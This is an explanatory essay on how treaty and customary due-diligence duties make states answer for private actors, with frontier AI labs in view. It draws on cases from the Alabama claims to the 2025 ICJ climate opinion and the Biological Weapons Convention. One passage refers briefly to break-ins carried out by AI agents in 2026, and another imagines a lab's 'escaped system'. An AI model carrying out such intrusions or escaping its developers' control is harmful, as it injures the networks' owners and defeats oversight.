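# How International Law Reaches Private Developers Through State Due-Diligence Obligations

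## How a treaty between states comes to bind a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties for the states that accept it, which lawyers call its parties. A company cannot become a party, and most treaties put no duty on companies. If a chemical firm makes a substance that a treaty forbids, it may well have broken the law of the country where it works, because the treaty obliged that country to pass a law against it, but the firm has not broken the treaty itself. Most international law about private business reaches companies through national law in this way. Rules for a frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, would probably do the same.

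Treaties rarely bind companies directly, mostly because governments have not consented to that. Governments make international law for each other, and each keeps the power to govern the people and firms on its territory. Enforcing international rules directly against companies would require international inspectors and courts, which governments have seldom agreed to create. Exceptions include the contracts that seabed miners sign with an international authority. In some countries, including the Netherlands, a precise enough treaty clause also takes effect in national courts without a separate statute, but the clause gets its force there from the national constitution.

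A treaty reaches a company in three steps. First, the treaty obliges each party to forbid, license, inspect or punish certain private conduct. The party then passes an implementing law, a statute or regulation that turns the treaty duty into a rule the company must obey. Finally, officials enforce that rule against the company.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires the appropriate state party to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activity in space. The United States does this partly through licences from its telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. In 2017 the regulator refused a licence to Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because its satellites were so small that they might be hard to track. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket, in January 2018, and by the end of that year it had agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. Swarm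 had no obligations under the treaty itself, but it paid because an American agency had rules and enforced them. If the agency had had no rules, or had not enforced them, the treaty would have changed nothing for the company.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

What other states can complain about depends on whose conduct broke the rule. The standard text on this is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify and develop international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary international law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of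 its obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when it legally counts as the state's own.

International law treats private conduct as the state's only in a short list of cases, four of which matter for companies. The International Law Commission notes that a state could in theory be responsible for everything done by its citizens and the companies incorporated there, but international law avoids this, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

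Article 4 covers the state's legislative, executive and judicial organs at every level, including local. A Californian agency's acts and omissions therefore count as those of the United States. Article 5 adds bodies that are not state organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm running a prison, and it covers only what they do in that capacity. If a state let a lab's own staff issue safety certificates on a regulator's behalf, issuing them would probably be an act of the state, but the lab's ordinary research would not.

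Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the abuses American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they happened. By that standard, a government's defence contract with a lab, or its shareholding in one, would not be enough to make the lab's acts the state's.

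Under Article 11, private conduct counts as an act of a state if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of Iran, though it did not treat the initial seizure as one.

### When the state answers for its own failure

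Iran was also responsible for the first days, before it endorsed the occupation, because its authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy. This second route to responsibility matters far more for companies than attribution of private conduct. The state is responsible for its own omission, not for the private act. That omission is easily attributed to it, since police, ministries and parliaments are all state organs under Article 4. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, calls this responsibility for negligence and distinguishes it from responsibility by attribution.

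After gunmen murdered members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil in 1923, the League of Nations asked a panel of jurists about Greece's responsibility. They replied that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected "all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to catch and try the criminal. The International Law Commission (1975) used the example of an embassy intruder to distinguish state acts from private ones. If the intruder is a policeman, the intrusion is the state's act, but if he is a private person, the state can at most be responsible for failing to protect the building or to punish him.

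The Outer Space Treaty goes much further. Article VI makes each party internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of non-governmental entities. On the usual reading, private activity counts as the party's own, so the party cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. If one of Swarm's satellites had caused a breach of the treaty, the United States would have been responsible even though its regulator had refused permission. The 2001 articles allow special rules like this, but they are rare. States accepted this one when hardly any private company could reach orbit, and no comparable rule covers AI.

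The usual duty is milder. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which requires an outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which requires a proper effort. For example, if a treaty obliges each party to make a certain act a crime by a certain date, that is an obligation of result, and a party that misses the date is in breach however hard its ministers tried. A state breaches an obligation of conduct by carelessness, and a bad outcome alone does not prove the breach. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of a separate 2001 text on cross-border harm, under which a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk, but need not guarantee that none will occur.

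Tribunals have generally read an obligation "to ensure" that private actors comply as a duty to do one's utmost, though the wording sounds like a promise of results. Many treaties combine both kinds of obligation. The party must pass the law, which is an obligation of result, and must then enforce it with care.

### What kind of rule due diligence is

Due diligence is the care a state must take to prevent, stop or punish harmful conduct by private actors within its reach. Businesses use the term differently, for the checks they make on their own risks. Lawyers broadly agree that the standard varies with the risk and the state's means, but they disagree about whether due diligence is a rule in its own right or only a measure of care inside other rules.

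The case for a free-standing due-diligence rule starts from the ICJ's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, finds that many governments repeat that formula when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace. According to Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, several states in the climate case that the ICJ decided in 2025 argued for a broader duty, one that covers more than environmental damage and has no minimum level of harm.

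McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, denied that international law contains any "general principle of due diligence". He argued that whether a state must take care, and how much, depends on the particular rule. According to Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, scholars have moved towards this position over several decades. The ICJ's climate opinion also called due diligence a standard of conduct. A resolution of the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, likewise first obliges states to prevent environmental harm in areas beyond national jurisdiction, then requires due diligence in performing that duty, including vigilance over private operators.

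Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes adding due diligence to the general law of state responsibility, alongside the rules on attribution, so that it could apply to all private conduct. He acknowledges that the 2001 articles contain no such provision, so his proposal would change the law.

The International Law Commission took up the subject of due diligence in 2025 and put Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, in charge of it. Her first report came out in March 2026. She thinks it is too early to settle what due diligence is, and Oyarzábal, a fellow member, agreed in the July debate. He also cited, as a warning, a study group of the International Law Association that gave up on the subject because it had no method that worked across fields.

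The two main camps are closer than they sound, because the *Corfu Channel* duty is itself a rule that a standard of care can attach to. They disagree largely about how wide that rule is. Ridings observes that the ICJ left this open in 2025, since it did not say whether a general duty covers harms other than environmental ones. If the duty is general, a state already owes its neighbours some care over what its labs' AI systems do to them, even without an AI treaty. If it is not, a complaining state must first find a specific rule for the care to attach to, and it is not obvious which rule would cover break-ins by AI agents like those of 2026. Recent rulings better support the narrower view. A government could argue for the wider one but could not be confident of winning.

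### Which states can regulate a lab

A state can exercise due diligence only over firms that it has the power to regulate, a power lawyers call jurisdiction. The least controversial ground for jurisdiction is territory, which lets a state regulate anyone who works or keeps equipment within its borders. Nationality lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they operate, and a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated or has its seat. The effects ground, which is more contested, covers conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. American courts have used it against foreign cartels since 1945, over the protests of other governments. States also set market-access conditions, which a foreign firm must meet before it may sell, land, dock or operate in their territory. Strictly speaking, this is territorial power applied at the border, but it lets a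 state influence what a firm does in its laboratories elsewhere.

Google DeepMind falls under all of these. Its parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware company with headquarters in California, so the United States is the group's home state. DeepMind began as a British company and has its main office in London, so Britain can claim jurisdiction on grounds of both territory and nationality. Google has data centres in countries including Ireland, Singapore and Chile, and each of those countries has power over the machines on its soil. These countries are host states, meaning states other than the home state where a company has staff, data centres, customers or victims. The European Union's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If a DeepMind model damaged a hospital network in a country where Google had no office, that country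 could claim jurisdiction based on the effects there.

A state may write rules for conduct abroad, but it might be unable to enforce them, because it is not allowed to send its police or inspectors into another state without permission. It needs something within reach, such as an office, a bank account, a manager, or a market that the firm does not want to lose. The duty of care also varies between states. According to UNIDIR, it depends on a state's power over the source of the risk and its awareness of the risk. A home state that can inspect a lab's training runs has much more of both than a state that merely buys the finished product. Several states may therefore owe a duty of care over the same lab at once. Each answers for its own conduct, and each will be tempted to blame the others.

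### What follows from a breach

The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, reproduced in full by the Centre for International Law (2001), place the legal consequences of a breach on the state, not on the company. Under Article 30, the responsible state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer guarantees that it will not happen again. A state that has neglected to supervise a lab would therefore have to start supervising it. The state cannot plead that its own legislature has blocked the necessary law, because Article 32 bars it from using its internal law as an excuse.

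The state must also make full reparation for the injury it caused by restoring the earlier situation where possible, paying for financially assessable damage, and, where these do not repair the injury, acknowledging the breach or apologising. Article 39 takes account of the victim's own negligence, which could matter a good deal if a hacked company had left a known security hole open.

An injured state that gets no redress may take countermeasures by temporarily ceasing to perform an obligation it owes the responsible state. It must first call on that state to comply, notify it and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. A state may take them only against a state that is itself in breach, so harm done by a foreign lab is not enough to justify them. They can still hurt the lab, for example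 by suspending a trade concession on which its sales depend. A government needs no such justification to close its market to the lab if no agreement forbids it.

Compensation is the hardest remedy to obtain because it is due only for injury that the breach caused. When the breach is a failure to prevent harm, the injured state has to show that proper care would have prevented it. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because nobody had shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had done what the law required. A state that sued another over a lab's escaped system would similarly have to show that the inspection that never took place would have found the fault. The other remedies do not require this proof. If both states had accepted its jurisdiction, the court could still declare the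 breach and order the responsible state to start meeting its duty.

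## What courts require of a careful state, from the Alabama claims to the 2025 climate opinion

Due diligence became a working rule of international law because of a dispute over a ship from a private British yard. In 1861 the American Confederacy sent agents to London to buy ships that could attack northern merchant vessels. Britain declared itself neutral that May. One of the ships was built at the Laird yard in Birkenhead, near Liverpool, under the name *Enrica* and the pretence that she was for the Italian government. According to *Swords into Plowshares* (Park, 2021), the American ambassador, Charles Francis Adams, did not believe this and asked Britain to detain her. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, who had received false assurances from the shipbuilders, replied that he could not act without evidence. The American consul in Liverpool then collected copies of Confederate agents'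 letters and sworn statements from sailors they had recruited, and Adams sent these to Russell.

The agents heard that the British government might order the ship stopped, so in July 1862 they took her out on what looked like a trial run, with music and guests aboard, and did not bring her back. The order came too late. She took on guns in the Azores and became the *Alabama*. Over the next two years, with a mostly British crew, she captured some sixty northern merchant ships and whalers, until a Union warship sank her off Cherbourg.

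### What the Alabama arbitrators decided

In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain and the United States agreed to submit the American claims to five arbitrators chosen by Britain, the United States, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. The treaty also set the rules for judging Britain. A neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out or arming a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power. It had to take the same care to stop such a ship from leaving, and it could not let either side use its ports as a naval base or recruit there. Britain denied that these rules had been law during the war but let the arbitrators apply them.

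The treaty did not define due diligence, so the arbitrators had to. According to *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, a neutral must exercise it "in exact proportion to the risks" that its carelessness would create for either side in the war. A British-built raider posed a high risk, so the arbitrators expected a great deal. They found that American diplomats had warned Britain while the Alabama was under construction, but Britain took no effective measures in time and ordered the ship's detention too late for anyone to carry out the order. British colonies then let the ship into their ports several times when they should have seized it.

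Britain's law was weak. In 1863, in a case about another Liverpool ship, an English court had held that the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 banned fitting out and arming such ships but not building them. In 1870, before the arbitrators ruled, Parliament passed a stricter Act that also covered building. The arbitrators held that a government could not justify a failure in diligence by "insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed". This holding is the most important part of the award for the regulation of companies, and Article 32 of the 2001 articles now bars the same excuse.

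The arbitrators unanimously cleared Britain over the *Shenandoah*'s departure, because Confederate agents had hidden her purpose well. But by three votes to two, they held Britain responsible for what she did after a later stop in Melbourne, where the authorities had negligently let her recruit crew. They also held Britain responsible for the *Florida*, another Liverpool ship, even though a local court in Nassau had released her. They found no fault over five other cruisers.

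On 14 September 1872 the arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They had refused to consider an American claim of about $2 billion for the cost of a longer war, and they rejected the navy's expenses in hunting the raiders. Britain paid, and according to Project Runeberg, a digital library of old books, the American secretary of state received the money in September 1873.

The panel was hardly impartial by modern standards. Adams, the American arbitrator, had delivered the warnings, and the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, had earlier advised the prime minister that the ship could leave. But even Cockburn, who refused to sign the award, agreed that Britain was at fault over the *Alabama*. The bigger reservation about the award is that Britain had consented in advance to the rules under which it was held liable. Later tribunals still relied on the award in cases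 well outside the law of neutrality.

### A smelter under an arbitral tribunal's rules

One of them was the tribunal that dealt with a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. A private Canadian company owned the plant, which was about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down a deep valley into Washington State. Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case* (1941) includes the 1935 treaty in which Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide the rest. In 1938 they awarded a further $78,000 for damage since then. They did not know enough to say how the plant should run, so they appointed two scientists, who spent three growing seasons tracking the fumes with balloons, aircraft and ground recorders. In the meantime, the smelter had to follow the scientists' directions and Canada had to cover the cost.

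The Trail Smelter tribunal issued its final decision in March 1941. No international tribunal had ruled on air pollution before, so the arbitrators drew on US Supreme Court cases between American states. They held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". They said this rule applied the principle behind international decisions "from the Alabama case onward".

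The tribunal then set operating rules for the plant, capping the sulphur it could emit each hour according to season, wind and turbulence. If a recorder six miles away showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the plant had to cut emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or shut down if the air was too still. Both governments received monthly summaries, and investigators from either could inspect the plant at any reasonable time. If the governments later disagreed about changing the rules, a small commission of scientists would decide. The company was not a party to the case, but the rules reached it because Canada had promised in the treaty to take whatever action the tribunal's decision required.

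Courts have rarely gone so far since, and *Trail Smelter* is better evidence of what a remedy can look like than of what care requires. The arbitrators never asked whether Canada had supervised the plant properly. Canada had accepted responsibility in the treaty, and they held it responsible outright for the smelter's conduct. They came close to imposing an obligation of result, even allowing compensation for damage the plant caused while obeying every rule, if the two governments made arrangements for such claims.

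### What a state knew, and whom it could influence

In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters struck British warships and killed more than forty sailors. In the resulting *Corfu Channel* case, Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and the International Court of Justice never found out. The case depended on whether Albania knew about them. The court accepted that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory. But because a victim can seldom collect evidence inside another state, the court let Britain rely on inference, as long as the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts whom the court sent to the coast reported that lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The court concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships.

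Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel to collect evidence without Albania's permission. The court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even if Britain had good grounds for suspicion.

In Bosnia's case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the court considered how far a state's duty of care extends beyond its own territory. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent them. Under the ruling, that duty requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, and how much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia had far more influence than most governments because it had paid many of the Bosnian Serb officers and had close political ties to their leaders,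 but it did nothing to prevent the killings.

The judgment also lowered the level of knowledge required. Serbia's duty began when it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and Bosnia did not have to show that Serbia knew of a definite plan. Serbia also could not avoid a finding of breach by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might succeed where one could not. The court said it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not laying down a general law of prevention. But the climate opinion repeated the judgment's phrase "all means reasonably available", so that limit has not held very well.

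### Enforcing the rules against private operators

*Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, is the closest of the court's cases to ordinary industrial regulation. Uruguay had licensed two foreign companies to build pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. Only one mill went ahead, which the Finnish firm Botnia opened in 2007. Argentina complained of pollution and of Uruguay's failure to consult it. The court said that due diligence includes "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules, and administrative control over public and private operators, such as monitoring them (quoted in Harro van Asselt, *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025).

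The court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. It left the contents of the assessment to national law, but the state must ensure that one is done before the project starts, and monitoring must continue once the plant is running.

In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached a 1975 treaty by authorising the mills without first informing the joint river commission. But after reviewing Uruguay's permits, discharge limits and water samples, the court found no convincing proof that it had regulated the operating mill carelessly. Argentina blamed that mill for an algal bloom in 2009 but could not establish the link. The only remedy was a declaration of the procedural breach, and the mill kept running.

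### The 2025 climate opinion

The court's unanimous opinion on climate change, given on 23 July 2025, is its fullest account so far of what a state must do about private companies. Vanuatu led the request for it after a campaign by Pacific law students. In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster (2025) describes the duty of states to regulate private actors as the opinion's "golden thread".

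Some governments had argued that private companies' greenhouse-gas emissions were not attributable to them. The judges answered that the emissions did not have to be, because the conduct at issue was the state's own failure to regulate. In paragraph 428 they said that a state may be responsible if it has not taken "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. Paragraph 427 gives examples of the conduct at issue, including granting licences for fossil-fuel exploration and providing subsidies.

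Under the opinion, a state must also have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. Foster lists other elements the judges considered, including scientific information, international standards, the state's capabilities, precaution, impact assessment, and notification of other states. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care the state must take. Because climate change is very serious, the court called the standard "stringent".

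The Paris Agreement, under which each party sets its own climate targets, is the clearest example of how this works in a treaty. In its 2025 climate opinion, the court treated the duty to prepare and communicate a target as an obligation of result, so a party that files nothing is in breach. The court said the target's content matters too, so filing one is not enough. The duty to take measures at home in pursuit of the target, including measures over private firms, is an obligation of conduct. The test is whether the state has used all the means at its disposal, a phrase the court took from *Pulp Mills*. To support the link between conduct and diligence, the court cited a 2011 opinion of the law-of-the-sea tribunal on seabed mining.

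Because the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is also customary law, it binds states outside the Paris Agreement, which now include the United States. Foster points to the court's remark that a non-party that does not cooperate with the treaty's members must itself show that its policies meet its customary duties. She wonders whether the court was hinting at reversing the usual burden of proof. One sentence in an advisory opinion seems a weak basis for that, but a claimant would quote it.

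Van Asselt finds the opinion restrained. Three weeks earlier, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had told governments what to put in their company laws, including mandatory checks along the value chain, emissions disclosure, and closer supervision of the firms that create the most risk. The ICJ did not go into such detail. It placed no climate duties on companies themselves and did not say whether a state must regulate what its companies do abroad. The silence on conduct abroad matters a great deal for industries where companies have their head office in one country and cause harm in another.

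### The questions a court would ask

No court has set out a single test for due care over private companies, but the rulings suggest five questions that a government should expect.

| Question | What the judges would examine | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Did the state know of the danger, or should it have known? | Foreign warnings, reports to officials, what its own agencies could see | *Corfu Channel*, *Bosnia v. Serbia* |
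| Could it influence the private actor? | Legal power over the firm, money, political ties, distance | *Bosnia v. Serbia* |
| How likely and how grave was the harm? | The scientific evidence and the scale of possible damage | *Alabama*, climate opinion |
| Had it adopted suitable rules? | Statutes, licence conditions, a prior impact assessment | *Alabama*, *Pulp Mills* |
| Did it enforce them? | Inspections, monitoring, penalties, orders issued in time | *Alabama*, *Pulp Mills* |

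A state that learns of a grave risk must do more with its existing powers and may have to create new ones. A court can expect less of a state because it is poor, but not because its laws have gaps. Under the climate opinion, a poor state must still use all the means it has.

States have found it harder over time to avoid liability by claiming ignorance. Albania was liable because it must have known about the mines, and Serbia because it must at least have known of a serious risk. In the climate opinion the court went further and said that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess risks. A government therefore gains little by choosing not to investigate risks. If it requires companies to report dangerous incidents, each report puts it on notice, and any report that officials ignored would be evidence against it later.

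Procedural failures are the easiest to prove. A claimant needs little more than the dates on documents to show that a state never assessed a project or never told its neighbour about it, but may need years of inspection records that only the defendant holds to prove lax enforcement. All of these rulings concern war, genocide or physical harm, and governments disagree about how far the same duty covers cyber operations, let alone those that AI systems carry out.

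### Why careless states seldom pay

An international court can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Britain and Canada consented by signing treaties for the purpose. Argentina could sue Uruguay because of a clause in their river treaty, and Bosnia could sue Serbia because of one in the Genocide Convention. Some states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance for most disputes, but China does not, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. Most of the leading frontier labs are in these two countries. Another state could sue either of them at the ICJ over a lab only with its agreement or under a treaty that already gives the court jurisdiction.

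An advisory opinion does not need states' consent, because a UN body requests it and no state is a defendant, but it is not binding and works by persuasion. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed the climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the states that voted against (allAfrica, 2026). The vote had no immediate practical effect, as Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reported, but national courts can use the opinion. One has already cited it in ruling that the Dutch government was not doing enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island. *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, by the environmental lawyers' network ELAW, reads the opinion as implicit acceptance that judges can rule on a state's climate inaction. For companies, the opinion's effect in national courts may well matter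 more than proceedings at The Hague, because national judges can make binding orders against a government, and sometimes against the company itself.

Causation is a further obstacle, and it is why Bosnia received no compensation over Srebrenica. In the climate opinion the court kept its usual requirement of a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the injury. A claimant would have to connect a particular storm or drought to human-made climate change, and then connect some share of the damage to a particular state. The judges thought this difficult but not impossible. Pollution from a single plant is easier to trace, but Argentina still could not prove it.

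So states have rarely paid compensation. Britain paid within a year, and Canada paid under a treaty it had negotiated. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, but Albania refused, and the two governments settled only in 1992, for $2 million. The largest recent award came in 2022, when the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in a war there. Most of that concerned Uganda's own forces, but the court also held Uganda responsible for failing to restrain other armed groups in Ituri, a district its army had occupied. Because Uganda was the occupying power, the judges required it to prove that its failures had not caused the injuries in that district. The court has not extended this reversed burden of proof to a state that merely neglected to inspect a company.

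## The Biological Weapons Convention and private laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention contains an express duty to control private people and firms, so a complaining state does not have to derive one from *Corfu Channel*. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). Only eight states were still not parties in August 2025 (CBW Events, 2025). But the convention has no inspectors, and each party largely judges for itself whether it has taken enough care.

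### What the convention bans

Article I obliges each party never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Legality depends on purpose, and the treaty has no list of forbidden germs. Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, is legal in the tiny amounts that doctors inject to relax muscles but illegal in quantities that no hospital could need. This approach lets the ban cover pathogens unknown in 1972, but it also means that an official visiting a laboratory cannot determine whether it complies just by checking what it stores.

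Article III forbids a party to transfer such items "to any recipient whatsoever" or to help others make them. UNODA's summary describes the ban on assistance as covering "anyone". But the treaty text, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, forbids assisting "any State, group of States or international organizations" and does not mention private people in that clause. At their review conferences, the parties have declared that Article III covers recipients at every level, including those inside a state.

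Article IV matters most for companies. Each party must take "any necessary measures" to ban and stop people from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons on its territory, or anywhere else that it has jurisdiction or control. A state must therefore have a law prohibiting these activities, which is an obligation of result, and make a proper effort to prevent them, which is an obligation of conduct. The treaty sets no deadline for the law and contains no model text. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the necessary measures depend on each party's circumstances and legal system.

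### From the treaty to a criminal charge

The convention has bound the United States government since the country became a party in 1975, but making biological weapons was not a specific federal crime until 1990, when the president signed the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*. The Act's stated purpose is to implement the convention, and it includes a clause disclaiming any intent to restrict peaceful research.

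The Act created section 175 of the federal criminal code. As reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 175*, the section covers anyone who "knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains, or possesses" a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison, and the section applies abroad if the offender or the victim is American. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress added a lesser offence, with a ten-year maximum, of possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner planned an attack. This offence applies a test close to Article I's purpose test to individuals.

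The first convictions came in 1995, against members of an anti-government group in Minnesota who had a jar of ricin, a poison from castor beans. In a later case, Kenneth Olsen, a software engineer at Agilent Technologies in Washington State, came under investigation after a colleague noticed printouts about poisons at the office. In 2003 a jury convicted him of possessing ricin as a weapon, and he was sentenced to almost fourteen years in prison. Agilent had nothing to do with the ricin and was not charged.

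A firm could be prosecuted under section 175, because "whoever" in federal statutes includes companies. American courts generally hold a company criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The Act also lets the government seize dangerous material and ask a court to stop the work. As far as the public record shows, though, prosecutors have used section 175 only against individuals.

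The convention more often affects laboratories through licensing. A 2002 law requires any American laboratory that holds one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins to register with the government, submit its staff to FBI screening and report accidents. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control suspended work with these agents at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a researcher had caught brucellosis in its laboratory. The university paid $1 million the next year. The same rules apply to private companies. They contribute far more to prevention than section 175 does, because officials can act on a missing report without having to prove intent.

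### Extending the duty to every state

In 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya's nuclear programme. A Malaysian engineering company had made them for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Malaysian police accepted that the company had not known what the parts were for, and Malaysia had no export-control law that would have required the company to find out.

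The Security Council responded in April 2004 by adopting Resolution 1540 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members. It requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to assist or finance those who try. States must also secure related materials and control their export and transit, with criminal or civil penalties for violations. The resolution bound states that had not joined the biological convention and spelled out export controls that Article III only implies. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law in 2010.

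Some governments complained that the fifteen members of the Security Council had legislated for all other states by adopting Resolution 1540. More than 180 states have nevertheless sent the Council's 1540 committee at least one report. Submitting a report does not show that a state's laws are adequate, however, and no international body certifies national laws under the Biological Weapons Convention. VERTIC's *Legislative Analysis Tools* describes one partial substitute, a service from a London non-profit that checks a government's statutes against the treaties and Resolution 1540 on request.

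The best official count of national implementing laws comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which administers that treaty, reported that 166 of its 193 parties had adopted implementing laws, but only 130 of those laws covered all the basic measures. The other 27 parties had passed no law or had not sent in the information. The record under the Biological Weapons Convention is unlikely to be better if a third of states fall short under a treaty with a permanent staff to follow up with them.

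Since the late 1980s, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual forms, known as confidence-building measures, on their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and vaccine factories, including private ones. The forms are not legally binding. Until 2021, fewer than half of the parties filed them in any year. *BWC confidence building measures*, an academic article, attributes the low rate partly to disagreement over whether parties have to file at all. The treaty's small secretariat has no mandate to analyse the forms, and an official told a United Nations session in August 2025 that the parties had last revised them in 2011, and then only slightly.

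### A civilian front and a religious sect

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the convention's original text, committed the worst known breach of it. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and did make some. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, where scientists developed antibiotic-resistant plague and prepared to produce smallpox and anthrax by the tonne.

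Western governments learned the outline of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that did not fit the claim that the work was medical, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

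The Soviet state created and directed Biopreparat, so its acts were the state's own and breached Article I directly. Biopreparat's civilian label was enough to keep the weapons program secret for some fifteen years. A duty to supervise laboratories offers no protection when the state itself runs the program, and the convention gave the other parties no right to inspect.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is a closer test of Article IV, because it really was a private actor and Japan had made producing biological weapons a crime when it joined the convention in 1982. The sect had trained scientists and money from its own businesses, and from 1990 it tried unsuccessfully to make botulinum toxin. In the summer of 1993 its members sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. After neighbours complained of a foul smell, local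 officials asked to go inside, accepted a refusal, and took samples from outside. Years later a laboratory grew anthrax from one of the samples. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the sect had used a harmless strain of a kind used in animal vaccines.

The police did not raid the sect until March 1995, two days after it had released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Japan had met its duty to prohibit biological weapons, but its record on the duty to prevent them is much weaker, although no state brought a claim and no court examined it. An international tribunal would ask whether officials should have recognised a serious risk from a bad smell and a locked door. In 1993 few regulators anywhere would have thought of anthrax. By late 1994 police had found traces of sarin near one of the sect's compounds, and it was hard to argue that officials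 could not have foreseen the risk, at least from the sect's chemical work. The police were slow to act partly because the sect was a registered religious body and they were wary of interfering with one.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

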